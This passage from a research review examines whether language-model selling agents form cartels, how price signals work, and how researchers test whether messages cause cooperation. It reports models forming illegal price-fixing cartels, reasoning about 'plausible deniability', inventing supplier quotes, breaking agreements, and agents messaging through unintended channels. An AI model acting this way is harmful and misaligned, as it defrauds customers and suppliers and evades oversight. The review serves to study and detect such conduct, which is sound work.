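The more useful finding may be that the sellers did not collude in 11 of the 15 runs. They shared a language, could message each other and had a reason to cooperate, yet in most runs prices fell or stayed low. The timing of the messages may have made agreement harder. Each seller sent its message and its price together, so it could not read the others' replies before setting its price for that round.

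### A simulated year in business

In these games, agents have little to do except choose a price. Over a simulated year in Vending-Bench Arena, they also have to buy stock, negotiate with suppliers and deal with complaints, so forming a cartel is only one of several ways to make money.

Andon Labs ran the Arena five times with agents running on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

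Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. That explains only part of the difference, because its rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number sent.

The agent's private reasoning shows how it reached some of these decisions. In the run where it had ruled out price-fixing as illegal, it still knew that the rule applied when it later reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability" and that, at worst, the rival would ignore the proposal.

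Fable 5 also recognized that it was in a simulation. At one point it considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that believes nobody can get hurt might behave worse than it would in a real shop. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so it did not treat everything in the simulation as harmless. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided conduct that was easy to detect rather than the most harmful conduct, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

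Despite the cartels, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both rival sellers, including GPT-5.5, which had turned down every invitation to join one.

In a later Andon Labs test of newer models, agents on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In one episode, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

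Opus 5 behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later still proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices. Across all runs, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT agent and one for Kimi.

So these agents reached agreements easily but had trouble keeping them, as one would expect when messages aren't binding. Opus 5 broke the most truces and still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Perhaps its rivals did too little to punish it, like the group of students that kept forgiving the same undercutter. But it also saved money by inventing competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and by refunding customers only $8.54 in total across six Arena runs.

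Counting only proposals or agreements overestimates the harm to customers, because an agreement that is broken hurts them less than one that lasts. Such a count would treat Sol's price floor as a cartel, even though Sol undercut it as soon as the others had agreed.

### Did training cause it?

Newer Claude models have not always behaved better than older ones. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs considered Opus 4.8 an improvement in alignment and Fable 5 a partial step back. Anthropic's training presumably contributed to these differences.

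Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced the lies, threats and illegal cartels in the Arena to training specific to running a business and to training meant to make Claude resistant to agents that try to deceive or exploit it. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared.

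Andon Labs' own results are less clear-cut. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no instances of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the company had seen in recent Claude models. But in the later tests alongside Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude in the Arena and formed cartels in 4 of the 12 other runs. The two accounts are compatible if "disappeared" refers to the lying and the threats. The word is too strong for cartels, which Opus 4.8 still joined after Anthropic had changed the training.

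The change seems to have made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. An agent that has learned to expect hostile opponents may be better at spotting scams and negotiating prices, but also quicker to see a rival as someone to threaten or manipulate. Developers might find it hard to teach those skills without also encouraging threats and manipulation.

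Successive versions of Claude differ in many ways, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in Opus 4.8 came from leaving out this training. A clean test would compare two models that differed only in this training. The higher rate of cartels with Fable 5 is also hard to interpret without knowing whether Anthropic had brought the training back. If it had not, something else must have raised the rate.

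Training models against hostile agents in simulated businesses can't explain every case. GPT-4 sellers agreed on prices in 2023, probably before any developer used such training. In the auction test, models from several other companies proposed price floors, and OpenAI's Sol suggested $2.15. The training may make an agent more likely to propose a cartel, but a model can apparently learn enough from ordinary text to propose one without it.

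### Did the prompts ask for it?

Critics can argue that the researchers invited collusion. If an agent's only goal is profit and it can message its only rival, the two may have little else worth discussing. The strength of this objection depends on what the researchers told the agents.

| Experiment | Wording about the goal | Wording about messages |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | "Your goal is not beating the other player but maximizing your own profit" | "open-ended discussions on any topic" |
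| Wu and colleagues | "Make sure your objective is maximizing your own profit" | "any topic that could potentially maximize your profit" |
| *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session" | "private message to any buyer or seller who accepts messages" |

The prompt from Wu and colleagues comes closest to inviting the agents to discuss prices. One sentence tied the conversation directly to profit, and the next encouraged each agent to ask the other questions. Two sellers whose only decision is a price can hardly follow that advice without talking about prices. The researchers correctly say that they did not explicitly instruct the agents on what to discuss, but this understates how much the prompt steered the conversation.

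Han and colleagues were more neutral about the conversation. Their only example of something an agent might say was "Smart agents are awesome!" Their sellers still ended up near the cartel price, so the reference to profit in the later prompt was probably not essential. However, the researchers also told the agents that this was "not a zero-sum game", which hints that both sellers could gain at once.

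In the auction test, agents could stay silent by sending an empty message, and the prompt didn't suggest what to write. But the experimenters did tell each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that a separate system handled strategy and risk checks. They wanted to focus the agents on profit, though an agent could also have concluded that someone else was responsible for keeping within the law.

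Vending-Bench Arena puts pressure on agents differently. The reference page *Andon Labs* quotes instructions from a test of Claude Mythos Preview. The agent was told that it was competing against the others and was threatened with a shutdown of the less profitable ones. An agent in this position has a reason to try any profitable tactic, including a cartel, but also a reason to betray the cartel, because a deal that enriches everyone equally doesn't improve its ranking. If Andon Labs used similar wording with the newer models, that may help explain why those models broke so many truces.

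All of these prompts therefore nudged the agents towards collusion to some degree, but none mentioned it, and an operator could easily write something similar. Firms want their agents to make money, and agents that buy and sell need to write to other companies. An email account that reaches suppliers will usually reach competitors too, so a careless operator might plausibly deploy an agent with both a profit goal and a way to message rivals.

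Prompts also can't explain why models behaved so differently under the same instructions. In the auction test, Grok 4 had games with high scores four times as often as Grok 3 Beta. GPT-5.5 turned down the invitations that Opus 4.8 accepted. In most of the runs by Huang and colleagues, a profit goal and a communication channel did not lead to collusion.

Prices also depend on how an operator connects a model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of sellers who could not message each other, in a market where the cheaper one gets all the customers. Some agents chose a new price every period after reading the full list of both sellers' recent prices, and they kept prices well above the competitive level. Others saw only summaries of past results. Every 25 or 50 periods, they assigned a probability to each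 possible price, and a program drew prices from those probabilities until the next update. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

An operator might choose the second arrangement just because it makes fewer calls to an expensive model, and competition would increase as a side effect. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor must examine the whole deployment, not only the prompt and the model. Messages between agents would presumably be another way for deployment to affect prices, but this experiment did not include any.

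The objection does apply to estimates of how often agents would collude in a real market. A figure such as 9 cartels in 12 runs is weak evidence of that rate, because the researchers chose the rivals, connected them and gave them few other concerns. It is better evidence of what the models can and will do when they have the opportunity.

### Agents outside the simulations

All the cartels described so far formed in simulations, but language-model agents also set real prices. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the company had by then installed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and customers could write to them with requests. The machines were in different offices and all belonged to the same project, so their agents had no rival firm on site to collude with.

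Financial markets are a more likely place to look, because many firms trade against one another there. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on language-model agents that trade, some of them with real money. They list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision, including the messages between agents, the contents of each agent's memory and the reason for each order. None of the studies they reviewed had kept all ten.

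If two trading agents made a deal, an ordinary order record would show what each bought and sold, and when, but not that one had written to the other beforehand or that the message had changed what the other did.

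## Can agents communicate through channels nobody gave them?

Two trading agents may not need to write to each other, because an order, a bid or a price can carry a message to anyone who sees it. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge the competitive price, and A switches to the cartel price for one day. A loses 6 by earning 4 instead of 10, but B may take the higher price as an invitation to follow. If A raises its price only for an hour in which 1% of the day's customers shop, it loses only about 0.06. A can also signal with the last digits of its price. A price of $250.17 earns practically the same as one of $250.00, and the 17 can stand for anything both sellers would recognise.

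Aumann's objection still applies when the invitation costs money, because a seller that plans to cheat can afford it too. B might find such an invitation more convincing than cheap talk, but if B follows the increase the next day, A can undercut B and earn 22 instead of 10, which more than makes up for the 6 the invitation cost.

### Bids that named other licences

From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding on all of them stayed open until a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders apparently used their bids to warn rivals off particular licences.

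The phone companies US West and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the FCC's list of markets. McLeod also held the highest bids for licences in two Iowa markets, $287,000 in Waterloo and $56,000 in Marshalltown.

| Round | Bidder | Market | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
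| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

The 378 at the end of US West's Waterloo bid was Rochester's market number, which linked the bid to the contest over Rochester. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to recover Waterloo. It tried once more for Rochester, lost its lead in Marshalltown too, and then let US West have Rochester. The three digits cost US West almost nothing, and McLeod could understand them because every bidder had the same list of market numbers, which learners whose symbols start with no meaning don't have.

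Bidders could also retaliate without a code. When NextWave outbid NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid on a licence in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave paid $256,000 more to get Harrisburg back and stopped bidding on Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of retaliation. In 23 of them, bidders put market numbers in the digits of their bids, and in 12 of those they soon won the licence they wanted. Bidders who retaliated without market numbers succeeded in 7 of the other 14. The comparison is rough because the researchers left out many ambiguous cases, but including the numbers doesn't seem to have made much difference. Rivals could often understand a retaliatory bid from where and when it was made.

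The cost of this signalling to the public is hard to estimate. Licences that bidders won directly after signalling were not clearly cheaper than others, and the estimated loss on them was $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But six of the 153 bidders did most of the signalling. On the two groups of licences open to everyone, those six paid $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation kept rivals away from other licences too. They caution that the apparent signals may be coincidental, and make no claim about what the bidders intended.

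The FCC later made bidders choose from fixed increments, so they could no longer pick the final digits. That rule doesn't prevent retaliation.

### Fares that nobody could buy

With these bids, US West and NorthCoast each risked paying for a licence it did not want. Airlines found a way to make proposals without that risk, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994). They jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected each airline's fares and sent them to the other airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems.

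An airline that wanted higher fares could file them with a "first ticket date" in the future. Nobody could buy a ticket at the new fare before that date, so the airline lost no customers by proposing it. Rivals could agree by filing the same fare and date, or counter by filing different ones. If the airlines needed more time, they postponed the date. A "last ticket date" worked the same way for discounts that an airline wanted to end. Airlines also used shared footnote codes to link fares on different routes into a single offer.

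In April 1989, for example, American Airlines offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered them on all its flights there. American responded by filing the same discount fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date that it used for Dallas–Chicago. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta then limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

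The airlines could make counterproposals, trade one route for another and explain a punishment. The students in Harrington and colleagues' experiment who could only announce a price could do none of these things, which may be why announcements worked better for the airlines than for them. The dates were of little use to travellers, since they were wrong 54% of the time.

The government sued eight airlines and the publishing company in December 1992. United and USAir settled the same day, and the other six airlines and the publishing company followed in March 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators put the overcharge at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The airlines admitted nothing and the case ended without a trial, so no court tested that figure or the other allegations. For ten years, the settlement barred the airlines from using first ticket dates or codes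 that linked fares, and allowed last ticket dates only in limited circumstances. They could still consider rivals' public fares when setting their own.

### Sellers that match to the penny

Anthropic's simulated sellers agreed on price floors through a private channel. Anthropic then removed every direct channel and found that the agents "price-matched to the penny via a public listings board". It describes this as collusion but doesn't report what the prices were or how they came to match. The agents may have been signalling to each other, but there are simpler explanations.

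Copies of the same model may choose the same price before seeing each other's prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, sellers running on a small Gemini model opened at 3.00 and sellers running on a small Claude model opened at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Matching prices were not always profitable. In four of the 20 markets where all the sellers ran on Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00, so far above the cartel price of 2.05 that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

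Sellers may also copy the prices they see on the board. Competing sellers with identical products often do this, because a seller that charges more than its rivals loses customers. But copying can also keep prices high, as it did for Tran and Yu's small model, because a price cut gains little if rivals match it straight away. Keeping prices high this way would be tacit collusion.

A seller is signalling only if it chooses a price partly for what its rivals will conclude from it. Anthropic could test for this by first hiding the board from the sellers. If their prices still matched, the most likely explanation would be that the sellers were copies of one model. If the prices no longer matched, the sellers must have been using the board, and Anthropic could then look for a seller that raises its price first, loses sales, and lowers the price again if nobody follows. A seller that only copies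 its rivals' prices would never do this. If such increases stopped when a seller knew that customers could see its price but rivals could not, the increases were probably meant for the rivals.

### Leaders and followers

Bichler and colleagues observed price increases of this kind among language-model agents that could see one another's past prices but not exchange messages. The cheapest seller got all the customers, so an agent that raised its price alone sold nothing. In a market of three agents, prices repeatedly fell towards the competitive level until one agent returned to a high price, which the others then undercut. In a market of four, early attempts to raise prices failed, but from period 74 all four charged the highest price allowed and split the profit equally. In another market, an agent kept its price high for about 200 periods while a learning program stayed just below it, and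 then the agent gave up.

These are single runs, but the agents' notes fit the idea that they were trying to influence their rivals. Among agents that read the full list of past prices, 94% of notes included ideas such as setting a high reference price, avoiding a price war or resetting prices after a slump, compared with 34% among agents that saw only summaries. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

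A rival can follow a price increase without understanding it as an invitation. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every period without one. From the third period on, the agent matched the rule's price. Both made sales at the matched price, so the rule kept raising its price and the agent kept matching it until both reached the highest allowed price in period 21. The prices alone might look like two sellers encouraging each other, even though the rule responded only to its own sales and could not interpret the agent's prices.

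*Who Leads and Who Collects* documents a more lasting division between leaders and followers. The collusion index averaged 0.73 in markets with two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers, compared with 0.24 in markets with four DeepSeek sellers. In the mixed markets, the Gemini sellers usually started with higher prices and settled at an average of 1.85, while the DeepSeek sellers settled at 1.79 and took more of the customers. The index was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers but only 0.59 for the Gemini sellers, which had kept the price up. Once prices had settled, the Gemini sellers cut their prices in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time.

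Economists have long described markets in which one firm's price serves as a signal for the rest. Gemini's high price had a similar effect, but it was probably not a proposal. The Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every market and had no information about which models they faced. The other sellers could still learn from that price how much they could charge.

It is even less clear whether reinforcement learners would learn to lead. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* leaves the effect of a price leader on deep learners to future research. A code like US West's would also need prices whose last digits barely change the amount. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners had only 15 prices to choose from, so they could not have sent such a code without noticeably changing what they charged.

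### Messages where nobody expected them

Language-model agents don't need to encode messages in prices if they can write text where other agents will read it. Anderson recounts that in 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately exchanged messages through systems not intended for that purpose. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents.

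The incident shows that an operator's agents may be able to communicate even if nobody gave them a way to. Those agents were not competitors, so the incident doesn't show that rival firms' agents would do the same. If OpenAI is right about the cause, training agents for teamwork inside one company might also make them more willing to go along with suggestions from a rival's agent. Nobody seems to have tested this in a market.

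### The line between explicit and tacit collusion

Cramton and Schwartz call the signalling in the spectrum auction tacit collusion, whereas the Department of Justice alleged that the airlines used their fare filings to reach outright price-fixing agreements.

Whatever the law counts as contact between firms, a useful test for explicit collusion is whether part of an action would be pointless if no rival could see it. US West had no commercial reason to end its bids in 378, and an airline earns nothing from a fare that nobody can buy yet. Both are messages, so collusion that depends on them is explicit, even though the firms send them through bids and fares. A seller that matches a rival's price to keep its customers would do so whatever the rival inferred, so collusion that rests on matching alone is tacit. The airline settlement similarly banned fares "intended solely to communicate" an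 airline's plans but left airlines free to respond to one another's public fares.

This test doesn't settle every case. NorthCoast might really have wanted Harrisburg, and a seller that raises its price for a day might be testing what customers will pay. In the airline case, investigators had employees' own words about what the fares were for. A language model's notes could provide similar but less reliable evidence, while a Q-learner has only a table of estimated profits. If it has learned to raise its price briefly because rivals follow, the table will show that the increases are profitable but not that the rivals' response is the reason.

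Taking away the agents' message box therefore doesn't guarantee that any remaining collusion is tacit. It may also leave investigators with less evidence. They can read an email that proposes $2.50, but they may have to run an experiment to find out whether a price increase was a proposal.

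## How can one tell whether the messages caused the cooperation?

An email that clearly proposes a price of $2.50 doesn't prove that anyone charged $2.50 because of it. The sender might have charged that price anyway, its rival might have ignored the email, or both might have reached the price by watching each other. To rule these out, one has to check whether messages depend on what the sender knows or plans, whether receivers act on them, and whether the outcome would have been different without them.

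In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) named the first two. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change the receiver's behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found that agents sometimes signal when no other agent listens, even though signalling then earns them nothing.

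### Messages that predict but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural-network agents on one-round games with new random payoffs each time. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged symbols and then chose their moves. The symbols came to predict the sender's next move, which looked like communication. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The agents could no longer gain anything by signalling, yet the symbols they sent predicted their moves about as well as before.

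The relationship between the agents' messages and moves came from the design of the network. Each agent used the same inner layers to choose its move and its message. Those layers learned to sort games by the best move, and the messages reflected this sorting even when the researchers did not train the message output. With separate networks for moves and messages, most of the relationship disappeared.

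Changing the message had practically no effect on what the receiver did in 89% of games with two moves per player and 99.9% of games with eight. The messages were also largely redundant, because an agent could predict its opponent's move almost as well from the payoffs alone.

The same thing could happen in a market. Suppose two sellers, A and B, can see whether a day is busy or quiet, and both charge 10 on busy days and 8 on quiet ones. Each morning, A also sends B a message, either X or Y. Over 100 days, the messages are distributed as follows:

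| | A sends X | A sends Y |
|---|---|---|
| Busy days, when both charge 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Quiet days, when both charge 8 | 5 | 45 |

B charges 9.80 on average after message X and 8.20 after message Y. Someone who saw only the messages could guess B's price correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% without them. But B ignores the messages and sets its price only by demand. On busy days it charges 10 whether it has received X or Y. If an experimenter shuffled the 100 messages at random, B's average price would still be 9.00, and neither seller's profit would change.

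Averages can also hide a message's effect. If X makes B raise its price on busy days and lower it by the same amount on quiet days, X will seem to have no effect overall. Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication, which tracks how much the receiver's choice changes when it is given each possible message in the same situation.

Even if agents listen to each other's messages, that doesn't prove the messages caused the cooperation either. The agents might have cooperated without them, as the GPT-4 sellers did when they got halfway to the cartel price without exchanging messages.

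### Closing the channel

The simplest test is to run some markets where agents can message each other and others where they can't. The result can depend on what the researchers measure. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues report that sellers who could message each other kept their asking prices above the competitive level, while sellers who couldn't did so only for the first ten rounds. Yet the sellers who could message made less total profit over the 30 rounds than those who couldn't. The messages seem to have raised asking prices without making the sellers' cooperation profitable.

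Closing a channel partway through is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may perform badly when it receives blank messages, because it was never trained on any. Profits could then fall even if the earlier messages had carried no information. The test can also miss a real effect, because an agreement can last after the conversation ends. Students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment kept prices high after losing their chat window, so the stable prices after Han and colleagues banned talk do not show that the earlier talk was unimportant.

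Language models add a further complication, because any extra text in the prompt can change what a model does. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In some games, each player could send one sentence before every round. Without messages, the players often alternated between their two actions, and one model, Qwen, switched every round in 91.5% of its runs. With messages, the average rate of switching fell from 64% to 19%, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose by more than 25 percentage points.

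To see what caused the steadier play, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, replacing the partner's latest message with different texts. The table shows how many percentage points lower the expected rate of switching was with each text than with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text the player saw | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
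| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Qwen was the only model for which the real message clearly worked better than both kinds of unrelated text. For Falcon, an irrelevant sentence worked just as well. Granite had become much steadier when it could talk, but its partner's latest message had no measurable effect, so the change must have come from something else, perhaps earlier messages or its own. The replays measured how steadily the models played, not how much they cooperated, but they show why comparing talk with silence cannot by itself establish that the content of the messages mattered.

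### Swapping and planting messages

A better test keeps the channel open and changes only the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which studies models that exchange internal data instead of text, replaces a message with one of similar length from a different test case and keeps everything else about the receiver the same. In a pricing experiment, B could receive an email that A had written on another day. The email would look familiar, so if B changed its price, the content would be the likely reason.

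*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of whether one agent's recommendations lead another to break safety rules, adds two useful controls. One changes the label that identifies the sender. The other delivers the message only after the receiver has committed to its action. The late message cannot influence that action, so this control shows what the receiver does without having seen the message, with the rest of the run unchanged.

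Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, used random numbers as a control. Pairs of agents running on the same language model played four kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. In some games, the researchers told each agent to send its partner ten numbers, without saying what they should mean. The agents often reused figures from the payoff table, and in one-round games the numbers they received affected their choices. Random numbers from a computer program, presented in the same way, had no such effect. But the agents' responses to the messages did not reliably lead to cooperation. In pairs where at least one agent had instructions to be selfish, structured messages tended to reduce it.

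An experimenter can also plant a false message. Suppose A writes that it will hold its price at $2.50, and in a copy of the market the experimenter changes the message to an announcement that A will drop to $2.00. If B cuts its price only in the copy, B is acting on the number in the email. The copies need to run for several more days, because B's cut will affect A in turn, and customers are affected by where prices end up. Planting one message measures only that message's effect. A cartel built over twenty emails might survive a false one, so measuring the effect of the whole conversation would require swapping the messages from the start.

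Experiments of this kind on competing sellers are rare. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes one. Before each round, every seller would either stay silent or announce that it intends to be honest, deceive buyers, or sell at a loss to attract them. The researchers would measure separately whether sellers do what they announced and whether other sellers respond to the announcements. Their theory predicts that neither will happen.

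### Would anyone punish a cheat?

Even if messages did raise prices, the sellers may be keeping prices high only because neither has yet tried a lower one. Pai and colleagues point out that economists reserve the word "collusion" for behaviour that deters price cuts.

Tran and Yu built an audit to test for this deterrence. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they make one agent cut its price for a single period, and then they let both versions continue. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the cut or from randomness in the models that the researchers could not control. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that follows to 1.63 in the next period has a response of 1, meaning it matched the full cut, and a rival that stays at 1.81 has a response of 0.

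A seller that cares only about today's profit will also lower its price somewhat when a rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut in this market, so a response above 0 doesn't necessarily mean punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that, and for evidence that the price cut was unprofitable. They also tested the audit on agents instructed to punish, and it detected the punishment.

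The table gives results for pairs of identical agents. The collusion index is calculated from profits. The response shown for Q-learners is to the most profitable one-period cut, while the responses shown for the other agents are to a 10% cut. The last column refers to the most profitable cut for all agents.

| Agents | Collusion index | Rival's response | Did cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
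| Small language model, untrained | −1.69 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Same model, trained against copies of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| Same model, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Same model, trained against a rival that kept undercutting | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, not trained in the market | 0.27 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

The two agents with an index of 0.96 show why the audit is needed, because no record of their ordinary prices and profits could have distinguished them. Both charged twice their cost in nearly every period and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. One had learned only to avoid punishment. When it was paired with a copy of itself, neither copy would punish, so either could have profited by undercutting. The other agent had learned to match price cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable.

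Even the matching agents enforced the cartel weakly. Only four of the nine training runs produced any enforcement, and the row in the table describes one of them. In a related test, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them. None of the trained language models learned unaided to start a price war, although a war would have been more profitable than matching against the rival that kept undercutting. In each run, the model tried a war in only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 responses to a price cut, too few to learn from. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a war, the small model learned to wage one in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had imposed it.

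Agents that so rarely start a price war would also give a learning rival little reason to take a threat of one seriously.

Of the nine language-model pricing agents without market training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. In one of those two, Tran and Yu changed its objective to the current period's profit but kept its notes, which included a plan to match any price cut. Its average response fell to 0.40, about what would be expected of a seller that ignores future profit. The plan alone did not make it punish price cuts, which fits the idea that enforcement requires patient sellers.

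The audit also casts doubt on an easier method. Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from how strongly a seller's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found this effect to be about twice as strong in a model told to consider only the current period. Such a seller has no reason to punish, so prices that move together are poor evidence of enforcement.

Researchers still disagree about what a response to a forced price cut proves. Pai and colleagues describe later work by Epivent and Lambin in which Q-learners punished price increases as well as cuts. A seller that wanted a cartel should welcome a rival's higher price, so the apparent punishment may partly be a reaction to any disturbance. Tran and Yu avoid the question of motive by counting any response that makes cutting unprofitable, whatever rule produced it. That seems reasonable, since losing money deters a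 rival from cutting its price either way.

Jussi Keppo and colleagues, however, argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that elevated prices are what harm customers, and that measuring outcomes is the only feasible approach because language models are opaque. They are right about the harm, but testing a seller with a forced price cut doesn't require understanding the model's internal workings. The remedy also depends on the cause. Blocking messages will not lower prices if nobody was acting on them, and a seller that charges too much because it misunderstands the market needs a different correction from one that punishes discounts.

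### Plenty of proposals, no threats

Tran and Yu also gave some agents a message channel, but in a trading market instead of the pricing game. Each period, two traders learn what an asset is worth and place orders to buy or sell it. A market maker sets the price from the total orders, so large orders move the price against both traders, and a cartel would keep its orders small. Each competitive trader orders 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset's value differs from zero, while each cartel member orders 0.53.

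With each order, a trader could send a message of up to 30 words, which the other trader saw in the next period. Tran and Yu told the traders that messages did not affect prices or profits. They ran 40 sessions of 200 periods for each of three arrangements, and another language model classified 300 messages from each. The table leaves out messages stating that the asset was worth zero, because trading little is the best choice in that case anyway.

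| Share of messages that | Qwen3-8B, rival's orders visible | Qwen3-8B, only total orders visible | Mistral-7B, rival's orders visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed acting together | 84% | 79% | 16% |
| Proposed trading more | 54% | 55% | 18% |
| Proposed trading less | 10% | 24% | 16% |
| Made a threat or set a condition | 0% | 0% | 6% |

More than half of the Qwen traders' messages proposed trading more, the opposite of what a cartel needs, even though the traders sounded cooperative. One wrote, "V is positive. Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit", where V is the asset's value. Mistral's 6% was mostly remarks such as "I'll buy if you sell again." No message threatened to punish a trader for ordering more than agreed.

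Messages seemed to move the market away from a cartel. When Qwen traders could see only total orders, the collusion index, here measured in orders, was −1.16 without messages and −4.83 with them. By the market's formula, average orders rose from about 0.91 to 1.56 units, more than twice the competitive amount. Two traders that both order that much lose money on average. The proposals to buy or sell together may have encouraged the larger orders. But Tran and Yu did not test unrelated text in place of the messages, so the longer prompt could also have caused the increase.

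When the researchers made one Qwen trader order more, the other did not respond, whether or not it could see the order. For Mistral, the measurements were too noisy to rule out either punishment or its opposite.

The channel was poorly suited to forming a cartel. The asset's value changed every period, so a message about buying today was out of date by the time the other trader read it. A lasting proposal to keep orders small could still have worked, and some messages proposed smaller orders, but nothing enforced them. The experiment shows that two small models can talk about coordination constantly without forming a cartel. It doesn't show what would happen in a pricing game, or with a model like GPT-5.2 that punishes price cuts without any messages. Tran and Yu accept that longer negotiations might enable collusion their test did not find.

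### What agents write about their reasons

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes that it is raising its price because of a rival's email, the statement may look like direct evidence that the email caused the increase.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They had nine models set prices against copies of themselves for 300 rounds. They then checked whether the factors a model claimed to consider were the ones that statistically predicted its behaviour, and whether its cooperative or competitive language matched its pricing.

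Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, with an index of 0.98 in two-seller markets. Its cooperative language matched its pricing more closely than any other model's did, but it was among the least accurate at describing the factors behind its prices. In one three-seller market, the agents wrote about responding to both rivals, yet their prices showed only one of the six possible influences between sellers. GPT-5 described the factors behind its prices most accurately and still reached an index of 0.56.

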